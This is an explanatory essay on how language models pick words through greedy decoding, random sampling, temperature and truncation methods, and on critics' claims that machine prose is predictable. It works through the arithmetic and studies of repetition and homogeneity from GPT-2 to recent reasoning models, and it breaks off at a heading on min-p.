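# How predictable machine-written text is: random sampling, set phrases in human speech, and measured variety

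## How a language model chooses words, and what predictable can mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by adding one short piece of text at a time. Each piece depends on the probabilities that the program computes for what could come next. Many readers find the result predictable, and some of them blame the method, reasoning that a machine that computes likely words will write likely prose. Others answer that the programs pick their words partly by chance, or that people are not very original with words either. The dispute is hard to settle because people use "predictable" for at least four different properties of text. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the programs work and a little arithmetic.

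### From probabilities to words

A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, often with a space attached, while text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Three of them make up the word *Trägheit* (inertia).

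Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Together, these probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In the textbook's running example, the text is "So long and thanks for". If the vocabulary held only four words, the distribution might be 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*. A real vocabulary holds many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them have a tiny probability at any given point.

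A separate step, which engineers call decoding, picks one token from this distribution. The software adds that token to the context, the model computes a new distribution from the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the token picked is a special one that marks the end. In the textbook's example, if the first pick is *all*, the next distribution gives *the* a probability of 0.77. Because the model only supplies the probabilities, a developer can change the decoding rule, which determines how a token is picked, without changing the model.

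The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. After "So long and thanks for" it yields *all* every time, because the same model with the same context always gives the same string. Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as generic and often quite repetitive, and say that practitioners do not use the rule with large language models. One problem, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is that the rule maximises the probability of the next token, which is not the same as finding the most probable sentence. It also falls into loops such as "I see I see", because a likely token becomes part of the context once it is chosen, and the new context favours the same token again.

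The other rule is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to its probability. On a line from 0 to 1, each token gets a stretch as long as its probability. In the example, *all* covers 0 to 0.44, *the* 0.44 to 0.77, *your* 0.77 to 0.92 and *that* 0.92 to 1. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.81 gives *your*. Over a hundred draws, about 44 would give *all* and about eight would give *that*. The idea is older than any neural language model, and Jurafsky and Martin trace it to papers by the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948 and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge in 1950. Sampling is now the usual method, usually combined with a temperature (a number that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw) or a rule that removes the least probable tokens.

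The common description of language models as machines "built to choose the likeliest word" fits greedy decoding but not sampling. A sampler picks each word according to its probability in the distribution, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one.

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

How much room does a distribution leave for chance? Information theory has a measure for this. It starts from the surprisal of a token, the negative logarithm of its probability in context: −log₂ *p*, in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, a token with probability 1/4 has two bits, and a token that was certain to come has none. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

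*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power *H*, which converts the entropy back into a number of choices. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of two bits and a perplexity of four.

Suppose the four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 1.32, 1.74, 2.32 and 3.32 bits. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to an entropy of 1.85 bits. The perplexity is two to that power, or 3.6, close to the 4 it would be if all four tokens were equally likely. In a second distribution, one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. The top token has a surprisal of only 0.04 bits. The others have 6.64 bits each, but they are so rare that together they add only 0.20 bits to the average. The entropy is 0.24 bits and the perplexity is 1.2, close to the 1 it would be if the next token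 were certain.

A random draw lands on something other than the top token six times in ten from the open distribution, but only three times in a hundred from the narrow one. A program that samples from narrow distributions is therefore almost as regular as greedy decoding, and knowing only that a chatbot samples, one can predict little about how varied its text will be. One has to measure how narrow the distributions of real chatbots are, for instance with the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens averaged over a model's own output.

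Researchers also measure the perplexity of a text, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal of its tokens. Perplexity depends on the model that supplies the probabilities as much as on the text, so a claim that a text has low perplexity is incomplete unless it names the model. In the textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin build three very simple models from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and test them on the same 1.5 million words of further text from the newspaper. The perplexity is 962 for a model that uses only how common each word is, 170 for one that also uses the preceding word, and 109 for one that uses the two preceding words.

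People can also do a language model's task of predicting what comes next in a text. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, correcting each miss. The person got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%. Misses were most frequent at the beginnings of words and syllables, where, according to Shannon, the line of thought has more ways to branch. Shannon attributed such guessing to a speaker's familiarity with "the words, idioms, cliches and grammar" of the language. Shannon estimated from this and similar experiments that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter once the reader knows up to a hundred preceding letters, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and in random order. Newspapers, scientific work and poetry were generally somewhat harder to guess.

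So human prose is also quite predictable in this sense, and some kinds are more predictable than others. A claim that machine text is predictable therefore needs a specified body of human text as a baseline. Low surprisal is not always a fault. *Glitter* (2026), which presents a tool for spotting difficult passages in administrative documents, treats low-entropy text as easier to follow, though it may seem monotonous. People who want to know how to renew a passport will happily accept some monotony for that.

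### Base models and post-trained models

Jurafsky and Martin compare the first stage of a model's training to Shannon's guessing game, played over billions of tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts it whenever the prediction is off. The result is a base model, whose probabilities estimate how text like its training data would continue. Base models make poor assistants. When researchers asked an early version of GPT to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable continuation, since requests often come in lists. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. They train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. They have people or other models rank pairs of responses, then adjust the model to make the preferred response more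 probable and the rejected one less so. They also reward answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics. Post-training changes the next-token distribution itself, before any decoding rule is applied. A probability of 0.97 in a base model estimates what writers would do, but in a post-trained model it also reflects what the later training rewarded, which can be very different. The chatbots that people complain about are post-trained, so a finding about a base model may not hold for them.

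### Four meanings of "predictable"

In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on how much the output of language models varies, Dhingra (2026) finds the field's vocabulary "deeply fragmented". Dhingra distinguishes variation within one response from variation across many, and variation in wording from variation in ideas. People who argue about predictable machine prose mix up properties in much the same way, and four of these properties need separate names.

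In the sense Shannon studied, a text is predictable when the next word is easy to guess. Surprisal measures how hard a word is for a particular reader or model to guess.

A text can also be predictable through **repetition** of the same words or sentences, as in the "I see I see" loop. Counting them is enough to detect this.

Predictable can also mean **stock phrasing**. The text relies on set phrases, word sequences that people use ready-made, such as "at the end of the day", or it has habits of style that let a reader recognise where it came from. Establishing this requires comparison with other texts, since a phrase is stock only if it appears in many of them. Stock phrasing also differs from an easy next word. After "at the end of the", *day* is easy to guess, but the reader may not have expected the phrase to begin.

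Lastly, the texts that answer one request may all be alike. This is **homogeneity**, a property of a collection of texts. Texts can be alike in content as well as in wording. Dhingra cites research in which machine-written stories were worded differently but kept returning to the same plot elements. Homogeneity may occur among the answers of one model or among those of several models from different developers.

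A text can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a hundred people ask a chatbot for one sentence about the sea, and 95 of them receive "The sea keeps its receipts in a drawer of salt." A first-time reader is unlikely to guess *receipts* or *drawer*, no word occurs twice, and there is no set phrase, so the sentence is unpredictable in every sense that can apply to a single text. The hundred answers as a group are still almost perfectly predictable, because 95 of them are identical.

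The same words can be surprising or not, depending on whose probabilities one uses. If the chatbot samples directly from its distribution and produces the sentence 95 times in a hundred, the probability of the whole sentence is about 0.95, and its total surprisal for that model is 0.07 bits, spread over some eleven tokens. For a reader or a different model, the word *receipts* alone may have a surprisal of ten bits or more.

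If a hundred people wrote the sentence themselves, one might write "The sea, the sea, the sea" and another "Grey waves, grey waves, grey sky". Both sentences repeat words, but they don't resemble each other. A third person might write "We had the time of our lives in Brighton" and a fourth "At the end of the day, you can't beat Cornwall". Both use stock phrases but describe different holidays. The next word can also be easy to predict without any repetition, as when someone recites the days of the week.

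The chatbot in the example is more realistic than it may seem. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page for faculty, reports a test in which one model was asked for an unconventional cat name three times at each of three temperatures. At the low and medium settings, all six answers included "Sir Whiskerflame", and four were "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington" in full. Few people would come up with that name, but anyone who had seen two of the answers could have predicted the third. Only the high setting produced other names, including "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and the similar "Sir Whiskerclaw". Nine answers to one question from one model establish nothing about chatbots in general, but they show that answers can use unusual words and still be much alike.

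Evidence about one of these properties therefore does not carry over to the others. Proof that sampling ends loops would settle the question of repetition, but every household could still get a cat called Sir Whiskerflame. A thousand machine-written essays may resemble one another without any one of them being easier to guess, word by word, than a student's essay.

Critics such as Cohen (2023), in *Can Engineered Writing Ever Be Great?*, hold that a system made to continue text with likely words tends towards familiar prose, and that adding randomness at the output does not change the underlying probabilities. One reply is that models choose their words partly at random. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), citing work by Holtzman and colleagues, states that this gives less repetitive and more human-like text than always taking the most likely token.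 Another reply, from the linguistic anthropologist O'Connor (2023) in *Forget the ChatGPT ‘doom-hype cycle.’*, is that people also spend much of their time reusing language they have met before, so ready-made wording does not set machines apart.

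## The critics' case that machine text is predictable

Cohen compares an unaided language model to a pool table. A ball that starts with the same angle, force and spin always takes the same path, and greedy decoding always produces the same text from the same prompt. Cohen calls this "a recipe for unvaried familiarity". When the essay appeared in February 2023, Cohen knew that ChatGPT did not run this way. Its developers had raised the temperature from 0, at which the model always picks the most likely word, to something like 0.8, so that it sometimes picks less common words. Cohen calls that an improvement but also a "hack", because the training texts have already determined which words are likely.

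Cohen's two other complaints are more about how people write and read than about probability. First, writers vary their style on purpose. Cohen's own newsletter often uses "for instance" and "nevertheless" and generally avoids exclamation marks, but Cohen will use one to underscore a point. Second, writers read selectively. Each person reads a small and rather odd selection of books, which leaves traces in their style, whereas ChatGPT was trained on text chosen almost indiscriminately. Cohen thinks a truly variable machine writer would have to be trained on what one person has read over a lifetime, along with that person's experience of life.

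The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of the case in two essays for *The New Yorker*. The first, from February 2023, likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. The programmer Willison (2023), who linked to it with approval, highlighted Chiang's remark that users had discovered a "blur" tool for paragraphs. In the second, *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024), Chiang argues that a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt supplies about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. It can take "an average of the choices that other writers have made", which Chiang considers the least interesting choices possible and the reason the text is so often bland. Or it can imitate one writer, which makes the story derivative.

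Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) that biased training data is only part of the reason machine text is narrow. They hold that narrowness is also inherent in next-token prediction, which "favors high-probability continuations" and smooths over outliers. The columnist Kyle Chayka made a popular version of this argument in The New Yorker's *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (2025), writing that AI "makes us more average, too". The linguist Emily Bender calls the resulting style the "LinkedIn average", as quoted in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*.

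### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Training teaches a model to predict the next word.
2. So the model writes the likeliest word.
3. So its text drifts to the centre of what it has read.
4. So its text is bland, and one text is much like another.

Few of the critics hold all four steps in quite this form. Cohen knows that the second is not true of ChatGPT, Chiang starts from the third, and Sourati and colleagues go more or less straight from the first to the third. But most readers take away this argument. Its first step is true, at least of base models, and its problems begin with the second.

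The model predicts a probability for every possible next word, and training penalises it for the surprisal of the word that actually came next. Suppose that after some phrase people write one word 70% of the time, a second 25% and a third 5%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average surprisal of 1.08 bits. A model that exaggerates the common word, with 90%, 8% and 2%, has an average of 1.30 bits, so training pushes it back towards the true figures. Sourati and colleagues are right that common continuations get higher probabilities than rare ones, but this is because they are more common in human writing, and the training objective does not reward a model for making them more common still.

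Some of the best recent critics concede that models learn rare things too. In *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026), Hua and Raley, one of whom works at the AI company Scale AI and the other in a university English department, write that a model learns them "but faintly", and that rare things count for "proportionally little" in the resulting distribution, which is the correct amount for something rare.

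### The likeliest, the average and the sample

Even if a model has the right probabilities, its text depends on how one uses them. The most likely text, the average text and a random sample are three different things, as a biased coin shows.

If a coin lands heads six times in ten, the most likely single sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, which is about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence of sixty heads and forty tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that one of them is practically certain to turn up instead. The average toss is 0.6 of a head, which is not a possible result of any toss. A typical sample has about sixty heads and forty tails in no particular order.

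If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest option, gives a hundred heads in a hundred flips. Chiang's "average of the choices" corresponds to 0.6 of a head, which no flip can produce. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made this objection in a comment reproduced in a forum thread, *Why AI Isn't Going to Make Art*, pointing out that no letter lies halfway between "a" and "b", so the program has to pick one and is then committed to it.

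The blog post *Why your AI outputs feel “average”* defends Chiang on this point, arguing that language models are literally averaging machines because they represent words as points in a mathematical space and combine the words of a prompt in a weighted sum. That is a fair rough description of one part of the calculation. But in the post's own example, a question about the capital of Japan in the Heian period, the averaging leads to *Kyoto*, which is specific and correct. A model that averaged the web's texts about Japan's capital would presumably answer *Tokyo*. The post describes averaging the words of a question, but only averaging the texts of the internet would support Chiang.

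Sampling at a temperature of 1 (T = 1) leaves a model's distribution unchanged. A model is well calibrated if the things to which it gives a probability of 1% happen one time in a hundred. A well-calibrated base model sampled at T = 1 would reproduce the frequencies of its training text, so a word that people use once in a million words would turn up about that often. The same goes for whole passages, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Dull and strange passages would therefore appear in their original proportions. Real models only approximate this, and an early error changes the context for everything after it, but the ideal case shows that predicting and sampling words does not in itself pull text toward the average.

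*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang's first essay, makes the same point with an analogy to orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing, much as a factory removes the water from juice, and sampling adds randomness back. The result is some version of the original rather than a blurred copy.

In *Why AI can't take over creative writing*, the computer scientist David Poole writes that a model tries to produce what "a random person who had written the previous text" would. This short description is more accurate than "likeliest" or "average". Poole still counts what it describes as a limitation, because most creative writers do not want what a random person would write.

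Random sampling may still produce predictable text, depending on the prompt. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had base models complete the sentence "time is ..." a hundred times. After the plain introduction "Here is a metaphor about time", one of them (Llama 3.1) compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When the team put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of that model's metaphors made time a river, and two other base models made it a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The test covered only metaphors, on five topics, and the team cut off the least probable words before sampling. People who write "Happy to help" may well go on to call time a river, so a calibrated model could repeat itself in this way. The calibration argument implies that sampled text as a whole will be as varied as the training text, but not that the answers to any one request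 will be varied.

Consumer products typically sample their words, as Hua and Raley acknowledge, and the claim that a model picks the most likely word is false of sampled text. The same complaint often includes two other claims that sampling does not refute: that machine text varies without purpose, and that it converges on one style.

### "It varies without purpose"

Joe Stech, a software architect who edits science fiction anthologies, makes the most technical version of the objection in *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026), a guest post on the blog of Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. He treats an author's voice as its own probability distribution, recognisable because human writers "break the rules in very specific, consistent ways". Temperature divides the model's raw scores by the same number everywhere, so raising it makes unlikely words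 likelier at every point in the text, whether or not they are useful there. A novelist might use sentence fragments only when a character panics, whereas a higher temperature would scatter them over the whole book. Stech concludes that turning up the temperature takes text from "suspiciously smooth" to "suspiciously random" without making it read as human at any point.

This is a good argument against high temperatures but a much weaker one against sampling in general. A model's probabilities depend on the context, so if novelists use sentence fragments in moments of panic, a good base model will make fragments more likely there and not elsewhere. Sampling at a temperature of 1 preserves that pattern. Stech accepts that a base model can approximate almost any author, and blames post-training for the damage.

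Stech is also candid that the article's main prediction, that the output of post-trained models lies closer to corporate communications than to literary fiction, is untested. One should bear in mind that the conclusion, that AI voices will stay detectable for a long time, suits a company that sells detectors. (The article's disclosure says that a language model suggested some of the prose improvements.)

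Evidence that machine variation has no purpose would have to concern where the variation falls. One could find the high-surprisal words in human and machine stories written from the same prompts, and check whether they cluster where something happens, such as a turn in the plot or the end of a joke. One could also check whether a machine keeps its odd habits through a long text, as an author does. Stech mentions one measure of this sort, which looks for patterns in sentence length over long stretches of text, and says it finds them in human writing but not in AI writing. Counting rare words would not help, because noise also produces rare words.

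Some critics make a charge that no measurement of variety could test. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. The paper argues that no communicative intent stands behind the text and that readers supply the coherence they find in it. This charge would apply even if every sentence were surprising, though people now use "stochastic parrot" as if it meant that models repeat themselves. "Haphazardly" is nearly the opposite of "predictably". The paper does raise a concern about sameness of viewpoint, because people in positions of privilege tend to be overrepresented in the training text and a model may amplify their biases.

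Chiang takes the same position in the second essay and uses it to answer those who point out that most human speech isn't original either. Chiang agrees but considers this irrelevant, because a sincere "I'm sorry" is valuable even though the phrase is statistically unremarkable. That may be right, but then the complaints about blandness and intention need separate support. A reader who cares only about intention would accept a bland human letter and reject a dazzling machine poem, whatever the findings about predictability.

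Hua and Raley approach purpose through surprisal, the engineers' measure. They argue that a program can compute surprisal to any precision, but that the number can't be used to tell an error from an invention. Their examples are a fabricated legal citation and the four-horned unicorns that OpenAI's GPT-2 model described in 2019. Both are improbable, but only the unicorns are a delight. Hua and Raley are plainly right about surprisal, and their point also holds for human text, where a typo and a fine metaphor can be equally hard to guess. It is less clear that the point holds for post-training, in which human raters read the text and can tell a joke from a mistake. Hua and Raley answer that the raters' many reasons end up as a single score.

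### "It converges on one manner"

The last version of the argument does not need the second step, because it holds that the distribution is already narrow when sampling begins. Temperature, in Hua and Raley's words, "disperses probability over a field the stack has already contracted", the stack being everything from training to the chat window. They attribute much of the narrowing to post-training and point to an asymmetry in its mathematics. Developers who train a model to please raters usually add a penalty for straying from the base model's distribution. If the base model gave a continuation no probability, raising it to even 1% makes the penalty infinite, while removing a continuation that had 1% adds a penalty of about 0.015 bits. This kind of training can therefore remove rare continuations with little penalty but can hardly add any.

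Pangram's guest writer explains why ratings might favour cautious text over idiosyncratic text. An idiosyncratic passage might get 5 out of 5 from one rater and 2 from another, for an average of 3.5, while a cautious, symmetrical one gets 4 from both and wins. Stech calls the result the "Annotator Consensus Dialect" and says it is not the statistical average of English. Gwern agrees, and says that much of the point of such training is to make the output unlike text on the internet. If they are right, Chiang has noticed something real about chatbots but given the wrong cause. The text would be drifting towards the raters' taste, and the third step of the argument would fail even where the fourth holds.

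The critics' own evidence for convergence is mostly anecdotal. In April 2026, Hua and Raley gave the 2019 unicorn prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, which answered that the claim was fictional and that unicorns are mythological. That is a single prompt, and they grant that current models produce whimsy on request. The essayist Sam Kriss, excerpted in *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025), asked the early ChatGPT for an extremely funny episode of "The Simpsons" and got a script in which Homer tickles Bart, Bart tickles Lisa and Lisa tickles Marge. Kriss offers the script as an example of what is wrong with AI writing. It is repetitive, but few people would have guessed it. Kriss also remembers older GPT models fondly for their unplanned deadpan humour, according to Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That?* (2025).

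The Unslop competition of 2026, which Hua and Raley describe in a footnote, is a better example. It offered $10,000 for the best piece of fiction written by an AI with no human editing. Entrants had good reason to make their stories stand out, and they gave their models lists of habits to avoid and had them generate and rate many drafts. By the entrants' accounts, the stories still converged on the kind of clean, restrained style that writing workshops teach. But the competition had no control group, and human entrants in a short story contest might converge on workshop prose too.

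To establish this version, one would need many answers to each of many requests, from several models, along with human answers to the same requests. The requests would have to draw out more than a chatbot's default manner, because critics who judge only that manner are, in the words of *LLMs and Literature*, "arguing against a very narrow slice" of what the systems do. Researchers often measure similarity by turning texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. The title of one recent paper, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), warns about the usual way of making that comparison. If machine answers are all about the same length and human answers are not, the resulting score could reflect similar length rather than similar style.

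Human writing may be more predictable than the critics expect. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* counted more than a dozen *New Yorker* essays on the dangers of generative AI to literacy, education and thought between April and July 2025, each under a "searching, plaintive" headline. Chayka's piece on homogenised thinking was one of them.

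## The first reply: random sampling prevents repetition

Most versions of the reply that chatbots draw their words at random go back to an experiment in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). The experiment concerns repetition within a single text, and the reply is right about that kind of repetition.

### Loops and gibberish in GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a base model OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the openings of web pages it had not seen in training, let it write up to 200 tokens, and collected 5,000 passages for each decoding rule. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

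With greedy decoding, 74% of the passages ended in a loop. Beam search, which tracks several promising continuations at once (16 in this case) and outputs the most probable, looped in 29%. That figure understates its tendency to loop, because its passages were shorter. Sampling from GPT-2's unaltered distribution produced loops in only 0.22% of passages, compared with 0.28% for the human text.

Each time a phrase was repeated, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to repeating it again. This happened with nearly every phrase the team tried, including random ones. Random sampling can escape such a loop, which greedy decoding can't do. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 at every step, twenty draws in a row will stay in the loop only about 12% of the time.

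The sampled passages made little sense, which was a different fault from repetition. The team gave GPT-2 the prompt about English-speaking unicorns that Hua and Raley tried on Claude seven years later. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while unrestricted sampling produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." Both faults show up in perplexity, calculated from GPT-2's own probabilities, which was 1.5 for greedy decoding, 12.4 for the human text and 22.7 for unrestricted sampling. Word by word, the sampled text was less predictable than what people had written on the web.

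A perfectly calibrated model would not behave like this, because on average it would assign about the same probability to the tokens it samples as to those in human text. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, the tens of thousands of improbable tokens. GPT-2 assigned each of them a tiny probability, but the total was too high. Once the sampler picks one of these tokens, the context becomes unusual and the next distribution is even less reliable.

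Human text was also far from the most probable text. Its tokens had much lower probabilities on average than those beam search chose, and it rarely stayed highly predictable for long. The team conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so a writer who made every word as predictable as possible would tell readers nothing. If chatbots always wrote the most likely text, the critics would be right about them. Holtzman and colleagues even doubted that larger models would escape the problem, arguing that training on one word at a time forces a model to "favor the lowest common denominator". Their argument is very close to Chiang's complaint, although the defenders cite their work. Their doubt about larger models has not held up well, since larger models have turned out to loop less.

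### Temperature

Engineers wanted a setting somewhere between the loops and the Bolivian Cavalleros, and one long-established option is temperature. For each token *i* a model computes a raw score *u*, called a logit. The software divides every score by the temperature T and then normalises, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / T)

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results, the form used in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024). A reader can do this calculation by hand.

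For example, four tokens might have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing them by their sum, 0.30, gives new probabilities of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the square roots are 0.63, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.32. Dividing them by their sum, 1.94, gives 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. The perplexity of the distribution is 2.9 at T = 0.5, 3.6 at T = 1 and 3.9 at T = 2.

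Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens by probability, so the most likely token is the same at any setting. As temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

A temperature of 2 has a drastic effect on a real vocabulary, with its long tail of unlikely tokens, even though it looks harmless with only four tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, which gives each of them two in a million. At T = 2, the square root of 0.9 is 0.95, while the square roots of the other 50,000 probabilities add up to about 71. The sensible token now has a probability of just over 1%, so the sampler will almost certainly pick junk. Low temperatures have the opposite problem, and in the GPT-2 experiment the loops became common again at temperatures below 0.9.

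### Cutting off the tail

The alternative is to discard the improbable tokens before drawing, which engineers call truncation. The common methods differ in how they decide which tokens are improbable.

**Top-k** keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2, it discards the tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 from the four-token example. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7, to get 0.57 and 0.43. The weakness of top-k is that *k* is the same in every context, although some allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one.

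Holtzman and colleagues proposed **top-p**, or nucleus sampling. It keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the first two tokens total 0.7, and the third brings the total to 0.9. Top-p therefore discards only the last token and rescales the others to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22.

**Min-p**, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. At a setting of 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and all four tokens are above it, so min-p discards nothing. At 0.3, the threshold would be 0.12, and min-p would discard the last token. Nguyen and colleagues recommend settings between 0.05 and 0.1.

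**Locally typical sampling**, introduced in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), is based on the idea that people avoid words that are too obvious or too strange for their context. It compares each token's surprisal with the entropy of the distribution, which is 1.85 bits in the example. The four tokens' surprisals differ from the entropy by 0.52, 0.11, 0.48 and 1.48 bits. The method keeps tokens, closest first, until their total probability reaches a set share. With a share of 0.5, it keeps the tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and discards the other two, including the most likely one.

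The methods differ much less when one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each. At the same settings, top-p, min-p (at 0.1) and locally typical sampling all keep only the top token, so they match greedy decoding at that step. Top-k keeps a second token but gives it only a one in a hundred chance.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains why truncation works. It proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the sampler picks has a true probability above zero, which loosely means that a person might have written it there. However, truncation may also remove unusual words that people do use.

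The results of the GPT-2 experiment show how much depends on the settings:

| Decoding rule | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 continuations) | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.9 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, at T = 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.86% |
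| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.8 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% |

Top-p at 0.95 came close to the human text on both measures, and so did top-k with a large *k*. Top-k with *k* = 40 at a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, also picks words at random, but it looped about thirty times as often as people do. Sampling prevents repetition only if the settings allow enough randomness.

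It is unclear whether readers notice the difference between the better methods. *Locally Typical Sampling* reports crowdworkers' ratings of stories from a version of GPT-2 trained further on fiction. On a five-point scale, human stories averaged 4.12, and every sampling method averaged between 4.09 and 4.15. The ratings were probably too blunt to tell the methods apart, though it is possible that all the methods had reached human level. Plain sampling at T = 1 scored 4.13, even though the sample story printed for it contains the words "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle".

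### Looping in the models of 2025 and 2026

Looping became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, and ordinary chat models now seldom loop. It has returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

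Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. The rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. Models also looped more on harder problems. Under greedy decoding, a small model called OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. In one of these loops, it kept restating that a two-letter word is a sorted pair of letters.

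Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to gaps in what a model has learned. Suppose that in the training text the writer takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and a weak model may not have learned which of five candidates is correct. It then splits the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. The restatement still has 30%, so greedy decoding picks it repeatedly. Here, choosing the likeliest token gives a dull result even though the training text was not dull. This fits the critics' view better than most examples do, but the cause is incomplete learning rather than a preference for the average.

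Raising the temperature mostly ended the loops. The small models still wrote much longer solutions than the larger model that had supplied their training text, because random draws helped them escape bad steps but didn't make good steps more likely. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Developers still usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for such models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

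Models can also loop without repeating the same words. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that keep returning to the same arguments, which the usual methods of removing repeated phrases from training data fail to prevent. Models may still loop outside mathematics when they have no set topic to write about. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of generations. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's.

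Sampled text can also get worse as it gets longer. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) stress-tested ten open models by forcing them to write 16,000 tokens of fiction without stopping. Another language model graded the text piece by piece. At a temperature of 1, the grades for all the truncation methods began at about 5 out of 10 and fell to about 2.5. When nine models could end their texts at any point, between 90% and 93% of their long texts at the same temperature were coherent throughout and did not end in a repeating loop.

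Anyone who runs an open model can also turn on penalties that make tokens less likely once they have occurred. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) explains that a penalty on single tokens affects the start of a loop and harmless reuse, such as a line break, alike, and that settings strong enough to stop long loops also suppress tokens the text needs. That people are still writing papers about repetition in 2026 suggests that random sampling does not fully prevent it.

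### The dispute over min-p

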